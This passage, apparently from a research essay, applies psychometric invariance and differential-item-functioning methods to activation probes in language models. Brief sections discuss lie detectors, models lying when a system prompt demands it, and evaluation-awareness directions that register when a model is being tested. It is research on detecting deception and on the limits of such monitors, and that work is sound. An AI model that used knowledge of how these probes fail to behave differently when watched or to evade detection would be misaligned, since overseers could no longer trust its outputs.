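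The repair added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer but the labels still follow the facts. The model gave the wrong answer over 99% of the probability, so in this part of the training data the true answer was neither the likely one nor the one the prompt demanded. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with these confounds in mind. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the characters.

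Even so, a detector can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. In Gemma 4 31B, the detector based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the three tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so some other confound must remain. The result also depends on the definition of lying. Someone who thinks a role-playing model has the character's beliefs would not call every low score in the second column a failure.

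### Making the contrast relative

Researchers who look for truth without labels for which answers are true face a version of the same problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which answers each question with both "Yes" and "No". The method then searches for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, and a second term in its objective rewards confident answers.

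The most obvious difference between the versions is the word "Yes" or "No". The method removes this difference by standardising the activations of the "Yes" and "No" versions separately, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) compares such methods with a classifier with random parameters, which sets a minimum for them to beat, much as a control direction does.

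The search begins from random values, and the result can depend on them. With 30 different starts on one dataset, Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, got accuracies from 49% to 90% in Llama-2-7B. They argue that the method measures consistency in the wrong way. If activations hardly vary along a direction, the two sides will look consistent there whatever they mean. The sum of the two sides should instead be small relative to their variation:

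$$R(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i \big(\theta\cdot(x_i^+ + x_i^-)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big[(\theta\cdot x_i^+)^2 + (\theta\cdot x_i^-)^2\big]} .$$

Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the centred activations for the two versions of question $i$. $R$ is 0 if the two sides are exact opposites along $\theta$, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. Solving an eigenvalue problem gives the exact direction with the smallest $R$, so no random start is needed. On the dataset above, this method gave 73% accuracy, and a variant that uses a difference instead of a ratio gave 82%. On datasets where the original search was already stable, both did about equally well.

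Removing the randomness does not ensure that the direction represents truth. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the difference variant was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem looked at the answers with the most extreme scores and found that the direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The solution ranks all the directions by consistency, and the second-best direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. A builder can use this ranking to check whether one direction clearly stands out. If several do, the prompts contain more than one contrast, and someone has to find out which one was intended.

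Controls can also change the prompts instead of the direction. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs of harmful and harmless statements. In larger models, this changed their two measures of consistency by 0.274 and 0.322 on average, compared with 0.030 and 0.073 when they switched between negated and rephrased pairs. The measures evidently respond to the word "not". But a strange string may also disturb the model for other reasons, so an ordinary word that doesn't change the meaning, such as "also", would make a cleaner control.

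## Testing whether a score means the same thing in different models

A score can pass every check within each of two models and still not be comparable between them. Psychologists face the same problem when they translate a questionnaire. If people who take the Polish version of an anxiety scale score higher than people who take the German version, they may be more anxious, or the Polish wording may be easier to agree with. Psychometricians have precise definitions of these two possibilities and tests meant to distinguish them. Applying the definitions to activations shows what we have to assume when we compare models.

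### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same standing on the construct get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi).$$

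Here $X$ is the set of answers, $\xi$ is the person's true standing on the construct, $g$ is the group and $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. Once we know a person's standing, also knowing their group does not improve a prediction of their answers.

Researchers usually test a linear version, in which the answer to item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i .$$

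The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer changes per unit of the construct, the intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer at $\xi = 0$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Researchers fit this model in every group and then require more and more of it to match:

| Level | What has to match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which items measure which construct | Only the make-up of the construct |
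| Same loadings (metric) | Also the loadings | Variances, covariances and regression slopes |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | Also the intercepts | Group means |
| Same error variances (strict) | Also the variance of the errors | The spread and reliability of the raw scores |

Suppose an item has a loading of 1 in both groups but an intercept of 2 in one and 3 in the other. Someone at $\xi = 4$ scores 6 in the first group and 7 in the second, so comparing the groups' means would be misleading. A two-point gap within either group still represents two units of the construct. If the loading in the second group were 2, the same gap would represent only one unit there, so gaps would not be comparable either.

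Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires at least equal intercepts, or equal thresholds for ordered answer categories, before comparing the mean scores of people and language models. Lin adds that comparisons between models may need invariance too. Equal error variances matter less for most purposes. *Can Online Academic Integrity Instruction Affect University Students' Perceptions*, which compares two cohorts of students, treats only the first three levels of invariance as necessary for comparing groups on the construct itself.

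### Differential item functioning and impact

Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a failure of invariance in a single item. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review the methods for detecting it. They begin with items that people answer either correctly or incorrectly, and they write $\theta$ for the construct, as the rest of this section does. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, then in the second of two groups

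$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (a + \gamma)\,\theta + d + \delta ,$$

where $a$ is the item's loading and $d$ its intercept in the first group. The item has no DIF if $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both zero.

If only $\delta$ is nonzero, the DIF is uniform, meaning the item favours one group by the same log odds at every $\theta$. If $\gamma$ is nonzero, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning its size depends on $\theta$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the groups do equally well at $\theta = 0$, but the second group has an advantage of 1 in log odds at $\theta = 2$.

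Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups in how people at the same level of $\theta$ respond to an item. Impact is a real difference between the groups in $\theta$ itself. Because impact produces different scores even when every item works perfectly, a difference in average scores is not evidence of DIF.

Sühr and colleagues point out that the MMLU benchmark has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law would raise its average considerably. They think it would be absurd to conclude that the model's general intelligence had increased. In DIF terms, the law questions have become easier for that model than for others of equal general ability. For someone who wants to measure legal knowledge, the same improvement would be impact. Whether a difference counts as DIF therefore depends on the construct being measured. Wallin and Huang note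 that a flagged item needs a closer look but is not necessarily unfair.

### Why the answers alone cannot separate them

Nobody observes $\theta$ directly, which creates a fundamental ambiguity. Suppose every item has the same loading in both groups, so that any DIF is uniform. Add a constant $c$ to $\theta$ for everyone in the second group, and subtract $a_j c$ from the intercept of each item $j$ in that group. The log odds become

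$$a_j(\theta + c) + d_j + \delta_j - a_j c = a_j\theta + d_j + \delta_j ,$$

which is what they were before. Every answer is exactly as likely as it was, so no amount of data can show which description is right. One description says that the second group has more of the construct, and the other says that the items are easier for it.

An anchor, an item assumed to work alike in both groups, removes the ambiguity. If $\delta_j$ has to be zero for one item, no shift is possible. The conclusion is then only as good as that assumption. Wallin and Huang show this with five items that all have a loading of 1 and have DIF effects of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Items 1 to 3 are sound, and items 4 and 5 are easier for the second group. Suppose the two groups have the same average $\theta$, and a researcher picks item 5 as the anchor. Forcing its effect to zero requires $c = 0.8$:

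| Description | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Second group's lead in average θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The three sound items now appear too hard for the second group, the worst item appears perfect, and the group seems to have a real advantage of 0.8. We cannot detect the mistake from the fit to the data, because both descriptions predict the same responses. If item 1 has an intercept of 0, someone in the second group at $\theta = 0$ answers it correctly half the time. In the new description, that person is at $\theta = 0.8$ and the item is 0.8 harder, so they still answer it correctly half the time.

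The shift does not change comparisons between items. In both rows, item 5 favours the second group by 0.8 more than item 1 does. The answers can therefore show that two items differ in how much they favour a group, but not which of the two is biased.

If the loadings may also differ between groups, the unit of $\theta$ is ambiguous too. Replacing $\theta$ by $k\theta + c$, with $k$ positive, leaves the answers unchanged if $a_j$ becomes $a_j/k$ and $d_j$ becomes $d_j - a_j c/k$. Researchers then have to fix both a zero and a unit before comparing groups.

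### How the tests work

The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts people into bands by their total score and compares the two groups within each band. Suppose that in one band 30 of 50 people in the first group answer an item correctly, and 20 of 50 in the second. The odds are 30 to 20 and 20 to 30, and their ratio is 2.25. The test combines the bands into one ratio,

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / T_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / T_k},$$

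where $A_k$ and $B_k$ count correct and incorrect answers in the first group, $C_k$ and $D_k$ do the same for the second, and $T_k$ is the number of people in band $k$. A ratio of 1 means no uniform DIF. Non-uniform DIF can escape the test, because an advantage in the low bands may cancel a disadvantage in the high ones. The matching standard is the total score, or the rest score, which leaves out the item under study.

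Logistic regression uses the same matching standard but does not need bands. It predicts the log odds of a correct answer from the matching score $M$, the group $G$ (0 or 1) and their product:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 MG .$$

If $\beta_3$ is zero, a nonzero $\beta_2$ indicates uniform DIF. A nonzero $\beta_3$ indicates non-uniform DIF, so this method can detect an item that favours one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers.

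Tests based on item response theory match people on an estimate of $\theta$ itself. The researcher fits the equation to all items and both groups at once, holding the anchors' parameters equal across groups. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether giving the studied item its own loading and intercept in each group significantly improves the fit. The anchors define the scale used for matching, so a bad anchor leads to the error in the table above.

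Matching on the total score has the same problem, because it in effect uses all the items as the anchor. In the five-item example, the average DIF effect is 0.28, and matching on the total roughly subtracts this average from each item's effect. The sound items would appear about 0.28 too hard for the second group, and item 5's effect would appear to be 0.52 instead of 0.8.

Researchers have already applied DIF methods to language models' answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated benchmark questions with the English originals. On average, 48.3% of items in the maths benchmark MGSM and 31.8% in MMLU had significant DIF. Among the flagged items, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points at the item's own difficulty level. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 315 safety prompts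 given to 61 model configurations in ten languages. Both studies treat the models as test-takers and the languages as groups, and neither tests activations.

### From test-takers to activations

For activation scores, a more useful arrangement gives the texts the part of the test-takers. Each contrast, meaning a target and reference that yield one direction, plays the part of an item. Models, languages or formats are the groups. The score of text $x$ on contrast $j$ in model $g$ is then

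$$s_{jg}(x) = a_{jg}\,\theta_g(x) + d_{jg} + e_{jg}(x),$$

with $a$ and $d$ free to differ between models. This is an analogy, and it breaks down in several places.

Researchers can run the same text through every model, but they can't test the same person as both a German and a Pole. Whether this resolves the shift ambiguity depends on what $\theta$ means. If $\theta$ is a property of the text, such as how clearly it signals an evaluation, it has the same value in every model, so there is no impact and any difference in average scores comes from the measurement.

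But claims about evaluation awareness concern how strongly a model represents that it is being tested, and this may differ between models reading the same text. Using identical texts therefore doesn't guarantee that the models have the same average $\theta$. Adding $c$ to $\theta_g(x)$ for every text and subtracting $a_{jg}c$ from every intercept again leaves all the scores unchanged.

Contrasts also differ from questionnaire items in that their scores are all computed from the same activation. The usual statistical models assume that errors on different items are independent. But contrasts with a shared reference usually have directions that are far from perpendicular, so their scores share much of their noise. A factor analysis of these scores might produce a single strong factor that mostly reflects the reference. A sensible test would therefore use a different reference for each contrast.

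Matching also requires more than one contrast. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes a test for questionnaires with one item, but the test cannot distinguish a change in the item's loading from a change in the variance of the responses, and the paper advises against using it when several items are available. With three contrasts, a researcher can estimate the loadings from the correlations between scores, and with a fourth can also test whether one factor accounts for those correlations.

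### Different offsets

The mildest failure is a difference in $d$. Activations in different languages or formats often have different means, and if a direction picks up part of that difference, it shifts every score in one group by a constant. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that a linear classifier could identify the language of a text with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding, in all six models studied. We should therefore expect offsets between languages.

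In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", and tested each classifier on translations. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 89% to 79% when a classifier trained on English was applied to Khmer, even at the layer where classifiers transferred best. They then added the difference between the two languages' mean activations to every activation in the new language. Across languages, this recovered much of the lost accuracy.

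For a linear classifier, this only moves the zero point, so all of the improvement must have come from correcting an offset. The remaining loss must have another cause, and Xiao and colleagues suggest differences in orientation and stretching. A linear map, which can rotate and stretch the activations, nearly eliminated the loss when fitted to pairs of translated questions.

Matching the means also removes any real difference between them (impact). That was reasonable here, since the translated questions had the same true and false premises. It would be unreasonable if the two sets of texts really differed, or if the researcher wanted to know whether the model recognises false premises less strongly in Khmer.

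An offset leaves rankings intact but makes thresholds unreliable. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained classifiers on textbook-style medical questions and tested them on the same kind of question written in the style of a patient, a clinical note or casual speech. In Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC was 0.733 on the textbook style and between 0.669 and 0.753 on the other styles. The best threshold for one style did not transfer to another.

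Uneven calibration is not enough to show DIF, because impact alone can produce it. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses activations to predict whether a model will solve a problem, and reports that the same score corresponds to different success rates in different languages. Suppose that in each of two languages, 80% of the problems a model can solve get a high score, as do 20% of those it can't, so the score satisfies Meredith's definition. If the model can solve half the problems in the first language, it will solve 80% of the high-scoring ones. If it can solve only a fifth of the problems in the second, it will solve 50% of the high-scoring ones. To test for DIF, a researcher should instead compare scores across languages for problems with the same outcome.

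### Different activation scales

A difference in $a$ can arise simply because one model's activations are longer. If every activation doubles in length, a projection on a direction of length 1 doubles, while a projection on the raw difference in means quadruples because that difference also doubles in length. The AUROC does not change in either case.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) studied the same problem in steering. They built directions for concepts such as Paris and added them to the activations of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they added the raw vector at a fixed strength, its effect on the target word's probability grew steadily with model size. But the vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times that of the activation, so the same nominal strength was more than twice as large an intervention in some models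 as in others.

They then set the strength as a fixed share of the activation's length, measured the target's log-probability relative to that of a control concept, and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73). They conclude that the original trend is not "measurement-invariant", meaning that it depends on how one measures it, not that it fails Meredith's definition.

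The result discredits the original evidence for a trend but doesn't rule one out, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Raw units were also not the only problem, since with the new outcome measure the trend was already non-significant in raw units and at a fixed layer, with a slope of 0.22.

Matching the size of the intervention also does not guarantee that the concept is measured in the same unit in each model. In a coarser test of five larger models from four families, the effect was 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B and between 4.5 and 7.1 in the others. Gemma may be far easier to steer, or a difference of 1 in log-probability may not mean the same thing in every family.

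Scaling can also differ between the coordinates of a single activation. *Don't Ask* (2026) divides each coordinate of a direction by that coordinate's variance, because a few coordinates can be much larger than the rest. Without this step, the separation between two opposite system prompts collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers in a model whose variance was concentrated in one coordinate. Multiplying all the scores by one constant could not fix this, because uneven scaling rotates the direction.

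A conventional invariance test would miss the simplest scale problem, a distortion that affects every contrast equally. Because the unit of $\theta$ is free, loadings count as invariant if their ratio between two models is the same for every contrast. Loadings of 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 2, 4 and 6 in another would pass, and a researcher would conclude that $\theta$ varies twice as much in the second model, when the true reason may be that its activations are twice as long. Loadings of 2, 4 and 3 in the second model would fail, because the third loading did not double as the other two did.

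Noise can also differ between models. If texts with the concept are at $\theta = 1$, texts without it are at $\theta = 0$, and the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the index $d'$ is $a/\sigma$. With $a = 1$, the AUROC is 0.76 if $\sigma = 1$ and 0.64 if $\sigma = 2$. Two models with identical values of $\theta$ can therefore have different AUROCs, because AUROC depends on the ratio of loading to noise. Researchers who rank models by AUROC need this ratio to match across models, but researchers who compare group means in surveys do not need it to match across groups.

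### A direction that picks out other content

The most serious failure is structural. The same recipe may measure evaluation in one model and multiple-choice formatting in another. If so, no rescaling can make the scores comparable.

A simple preliminary check is whether the score works within each group. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained a classifier in each of 17 languages to study transfer between them. In four languages, the classifier did no better than guessing even on the language it was trained on, with accuracies from 0.375 in Hindi to 0.497 in Arabic. Poor transfer to or from such a language is not evidence about whether two languages share a structure.

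Noël's framing pairs provide evidence of the same kind of failure between models. In an analysis of seven models from three families, Noël estimated that family alone accounted for none of the variance in the scores, while the interaction between family and framing pair accounted for 9.3%. In a table of averages, DIF appears as an interaction between item and group. But Noël's analysis is not a DIF test, because it uses one AUROC-based score for each combination of model, framing pair and block of items, and so doesn't compare texts at the same level of $\theta$.

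Models may represent broad distinctions more similarly than fine ones. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that models arrange sentences similarly overall but differ more in which sentences they place close together. A contrast between cheerful and gloomy text may therefore be easier to compare across models than one between an audit and a leaderboard, although the paper does not test this.

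A score that passes a test of structure may still not measure the intended concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that classifiers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct track prompt format. If evaluation-awareness directions do the same in every model, their scores may be fully invariant, but they would be comparable measures of format.

### No full test so far

No published study seems to have run a full invariance test on activation scores, which would use several contrasts and the same texts in each model, and test structure, loadings and intercepts in turn. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It builds contrastive directions for psychological constructs in 14 models and compares their geometry with the models' questionnaire answers, which amplify the patterns found in human data. Models with stronger internal structure tended to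 amplify these patterns more, with a correlation of 0.68 across models and 0.90 among the seven trained to follow instructions. These correlations compare only two numbers per model, so they do not establish that a given contrast has the same loading in each model.

Work on cultural values has a similar gap. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) points out that earlier studies found directions for cultural values in activations and steered along them, but did not establish that different models use the same directions.

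### Objections to the approach

Much of psychometrics assumes that the subjects are a sample from a population, which models are not. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from a few originals, and ask what a representative sample would be. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, decided against using factor analysis on their 17 models for this reason.

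The objection is strong when models are the test-takers but weaker when texts are, because a researcher can define a population of texts, sample from it, and compare two particular models just as survey researchers compare two particular countries. The objection still applies to claims about models in general, such as a claim that awareness grows with size. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own results, since the Qwen3 models are separate training runs rather than one model at different sizes. The unit of analysis can also matter a great deal. *The Score Is Not the Structure* reports a trend that was highly significant when pairs of languages counted as independent ($p = 0.0006$) but not significant when the 17 languages were the unit ($p = 0.155$).

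Another objection is that human constructs may not apply to models at all. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a personality test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. An average score similar to that of humans is weak evidence that the construct applies. Many personality scales count agreement toward the trait on some items and against it on others, so a model that always chooses the same option can score near the midpoint, close to the human average.

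More worryingly, Jung and colleagues found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not predict their behaviour on related tasks, and sometimes correlated with it negatively, even though the tests correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. For example, scores on the sexism test did not match how much sexist language the models used in reference letters.

This is a good argument against borrowing human tests, but a weaker one against invariance testing, which does not require a human group. Sühr and colleagues themselves want constructs designed for models, and evaluation awareness could be one. A failed invariance test would also be informative, because it would suggest that either the measure is flawed or the construct differs between the models. But the results from Jung and colleagues suggest that sensible correlations between measures are not enough,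 so a researcher would still have to check that the score predicts behaviour.

Some survey researchers think measurement invariance is too strict a standard. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that it is "rarely appropriate" for comparative research in psychology. Critics point out that full invariance rarely holds across many countries. They also argue that an average can be meaningful even when items and groups interact, as a drug's average effect is meaningful even if it helps some patients more than others. Removing the items with DIF may then do more harm than good, because it changes the concept being measured. Some would rather judge a measure by whether it correlates as expected with other variables. Defenders of invariance reply that such correlations already assume comparable scores.

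The critics' objection is valid when the set of items is fixed and everyone accepts it as the definition of the concept. In the five-item example, the second group does better by an average of 0.28 in log odds at the same $\theta$. If all five items belong to the concept by definition, that advantage is real and needs no correction. Contrastive scores rarely have such an agreed set. Researchers choose their own contrasts, and a different choice can reverse the models' ranking.

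A less demanding test is whether the ranking of models is stable. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with a choice between two defensible actions, and gave 11 of the models a Russian translation as well. The models kept much the same order across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even though absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Rankings can evidently be stable without equal intercepts. However, Noël's Qwen2.5 models had almost no stable order across framing pairs, so stability in one measure doesn't justify assuming it in another.

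## Putting scores from different models on a common scale

Psychometricians rarely know that an item works the same way in every group, so they have developed several methods that don't require such an item. Each method instead assumes something about how DIF is spread across the items. Wallin and Huang stress that the responses alone cannot justify any of these assumptions.

Suppose that five contrasts each give a direction in models A and B, and a researcher scores the same evaluation texts with all of them. To put the scores in a common unit, the researcher subtracts the median score of a control corpus and divides by the corpus's spread. Model B's average is then higher than model A's by 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.60 and 0.75 under the five contrasts. If every contrast has a loading of 1, each gap is

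$$D_j = \Delta + \delta_j ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the real difference between the models and $\delta_j$ is the DIF of contrast $j$. There are five gaps and six unknowns, so the researcher needs one more condition. These are the results of four possible conditions:

| Condition | Model difference Δ | DIF of contrast 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1 is the anchor | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
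| Median of the gaps | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Mean of the gaps | 0.336 | −0.236 | −0.216 | −0.226 | 0.264 | 0.414 |
| Contrast 5 is the anchor | 0.75 | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0 |

All four rows reproduce the five gaps exactly, and the differences between contrasts are the same whichever condition the researcher picks. For example, contrast 5 favours model B by 0.65 more than contrast 1 does in every row.

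### Anchors chosen in advance

The oldest remedy is to choose an anchor before looking at the results and set its DIF to zero. This works only if the anchor really has no DIF, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the scores.

The choice of anchor matters more when a scale is short, because each question plays a large part in defining the trait. Zheng (2026) makes this point in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, which studies a scale that American surveys use to measure authoritarianism with four questions about child-rearing. Black respondents score higher on it than white respondents, but a preference for children who respect their elders may reflect family norms rather than a liking for hierarchy. When Zheng held only the anchor items equal across groups, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Most contrastive studies likewise have four contrasts or fewer.

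Using several anchors provides a partial check. If contrasts 1 and 5 are both anchors, $\Delta$ has to be both 0.10 and 0.75, which is an obvious conflict. Contrasts 4 and 5 disagree by only 0.15, so they might both be accepted even if they share the same fault. According to Wallin and Huang, adding anchors makes the link between groups more precise but also makes it more likely that one of the anchors is bad.

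Texts can also serve as anchors. Subtracting the control median, as the researcher in the example did, assumes that ordinary text has the same level of the concept in both models. If model B treats ordinary requests as slightly more test-like than model A does, the subtraction hides this difference and makes every gap too small. Better anchors might be texts that both models classify the same way, and with similar confidence, when asked directly. Their answers would at least provide evidence that doesn't depend on the directions.

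### Anchors selected from the data

Researchers often choose anchors from the data, using a procedure called purification. They start with every item as an anchor, estimate each item's DIF against that set, and remove the items with large DIF. Then they re-estimate DIF using the remaining anchors and repeat until the set stops changing.

In the example, the five gaps average 0.336. If the researcher removes every contrast whose gap is more than 0.25 from this average, contrasts 1, 2 and 3 remain. Their gaps average 0.11 and are all within 0.01 of that average, so the procedure stops with $\Delta = 0.11$. But if the cutoff is 0.20, the first round removes all five contrasts, because the two large gaps raise the average so much that no gap is within 0.20 of it.

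This is an extreme case of swamping, where bad items make sound ones look bad. Bad items can also hide one another, which is called masking. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) warn in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that purification can suffer from both when several items have DIF. Purification works only if the starting average is close enough to the truth for it to keep the sound items. Settling on a set of items does not show that the set is sound.

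*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) points out that different detection methods can disagree about which items have significant DIF, so the choice of method could also affect which items are selected as anchors.

Purification also uses the same data to pick the anchors and to test the other items. The p-values are calculated as if the anchors had been chosen in advance, and Chen and colleagues note that the false positive rate may no longer be controlled. With contrastive scores, one can select contrasts on half of the texts and estimate $\Delta$ on the other half. This protects against chance patterns in the texts, but not against an unlucky set of contrasts, since both halves use the same ones.

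### Sum-to-zero constraints and the median

A sum-to-zero constraint on the DIF effects makes $\Delta$ the mean gap, 0.336. This assumes that the contrasts' undeserved advantages and disadvantages for a model cancel out. Like a grand-mean reference, the result depends on which contrasts are on the list. If most of them give higher scores for exam formatting, the mean will favor the model that responds more to it.

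A Bayesian alternative lets every item have a little DIF by giving each $\delta_j$ a normal prior centred on zero. If the contrasts are equally precise and the researcher has no prior information about $\Delta$, the most probable value of $\Delta$ is again the mean, so this approach handles the two large gaps no better.

The median rule instead assumes that most items have no DIF. It chooses the $\Delta$ that makes the total size of the DIF effects as small as possible:

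$$\hat\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta}\sum_j |D_j - \Delta| .$$

In the example, the total is 1.14 at the median of 0.12, 1.356 at the mean and 2.07 with contrast 5 as the anchor. Statisticians call this a minimum-$L_1$ rule, where $L_1$ refers to a sum of absolute values. Chen and colleagues worked out when the rule recovers the true difference and derived valid confidence intervals and p-values for each item's DIF without requiring known anchors.

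With equal loadings, the rule works if more than half of the items are free of DIF. It also works with fewer if under half of the effects are positive and under half are negative. For example, if the effects are −0.5, −0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, only one item is free of DIF, but the median effect is still zero.

A minority of bad items has little effect on the median, but the median fails abruptly once they are no longer a minority. If the researcher adds a sixth contrast with a gap of 0.75, every value of $\Delta$ from 0.12 to 0.60 minimises the sum. A seventh with the same gap moves the median to 0.60. The mean rises gradually, from 0.336 to 0.405 and then to 0.454.

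When loadings differ, the rule minimises $\sum_j |D_j - a_j\Delta|$, and the solution is the median of the ratios $D_j/a_j$, weighted by $a_j$. Suppose contrasts 4 and 5 respond twice as strongly as the others. Their ratios are 0.30 and 0.375, and together they have four of the seven units of weight, more than the other three contrasts combined, so the estimate becomes 0.30.

A related technique, the lasso, penalises the total size of the DIF effects while fitting the model, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Those zeros come partly from the penalty, so they are not independent evidence that the items are free of DIF.

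### Alignment and robust scaling

Alignment is designed for comparing many groups. It gives each group its own mean and unit, then chooses the values that leave the simplest pattern of DIF, with a few large differences rather than many medium ones. The usual penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so one difference of 0.64 adds 0.8 to the penalty, while four differences of 0.16 add 1.6, although they also sum to 0.64. In the example, the penalty is smallest at $\Delta = 0.11$.

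For contrastive scores, a researcher would estimate every contrast's loading and intercept in every model, then align all the models at once. This assumes that most contrasts have nearly the same loading and intercept in most models, and that the exceptions are few and large.

Robust scaling, a version of which Wallin and Huang cite from Halpin, treats items with DIF as outliers. The researcher starts from a provisional $\Delta$, gives each contrast a weight that falls as its gap gets further from $\Delta$, and ignores contrasts beyond a cutoff. The weighted average becomes the new $\Delta$, and the process repeats. Starting from the median with a cutoff of 0.30, contrasts 4 and 5 get no weight and the estimate settles at 0.11. Starting from 0.70, contrasts 1 to 3 get no weight and the estimate settles at 0.675. The method therefore needs the contrasts without DIF to form the main cluster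 and the starting value to be near that cluster.

### Comparing pairs of contrasts

It is possible to avoid choosing $\Delta$ altogether. Subtracting one gap from another gives

$$D_j - D_l = \delta_j - \delta_l ,$$

which contains no $\Delta$. Bechger and Maris built a test for test items on this idea. In the example, contrasts 1 to 3 agree to within 0.02, while contrasts 4 and 5 favour model B by 0.48 to 0.65 more than those three do. The comparison cannot show which of two contrasts is faulty, and Wallin and Huang point out that two items that agree may both be faulty. It also says nothing about which model has more of the concept.

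The zero point of a contrastive score can move separately for every contrast in every model, and moving one zero point changes $D_j - D_l$. Comparing two texts under the same contrast cancels the zero point, but the models' units still matter.

For a whole table of scores, double centring makes all the pairwise comparisons at once. From each entry $m_{gj}$, for model $g$ and contrast $j$, it subtracts the model's mean and the contrast's mean and adds back the overall mean:

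$$m'_{gj} = m_{gj} - \bar m_{g\cdot} - \bar m_{\cdot j} + \bar m .$$

This removes any tendency of a model to score high on every contrast and of a contrast to score high in every model. It leaves only the interaction between model and contrast, so it discards the overall difference between models that most researchers want to know.

### Safety prompts in ten languages

Two studies apply these methods to language models, though both analyse the models' answers, not their activations. The first, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations on 315 prompts in ten languages. It collected ten responses from each configuration to each prompt in each language, about 1.9 million in all, and used GPT-5.2 to judge whether they were safe.

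The researchers' statistical model has one parameter for how much harder a language makes prompts in general, and one for each prompt for how much more it affects that prompt's difficulty, called differential item functioning (DIF). Raising the general parameter and lowering all the prompt-specific ones by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so the researchers needed anchors.

They tried purification first, but it left no anchors. A prompt that worked the same way in one pair of languages often didn't in another, so hardly any passed in all ten. They then set aside prompts that almost always or almost never got a safe response, computed a standard DIF statistic between English and each other language, and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. They gave the DIF of these prompts a narrow prior around zero instead of fixing it at exactly zero. For the other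 prompts, they used a prior that shrinks most effects towards zero but allows a few large ones.

This selection is circular, because the researchers had to compute the DIF statistic before they had a common scale. Two methods that match on total scores instead of a common scale gave some support for the selection. Under one of them, the anchors had a median DIF statistic of 20.0, compared with 51.8 for the other candidates, but the method still flagged the average anchor for non-uniform DIF in 3 of the 9 languages.

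The researchers also tested the selection on simulated responses, where they knew which prompts had DIF because they had planted it. They varied the share of prompts with DIF and its direction, and ran 300 simulations for each combination. The table gives the average share of the 40 selected anchors that had DIF:

| Prompts with DIF | Half harder, half easier | All harder | Mixed as in the real estimates |
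|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
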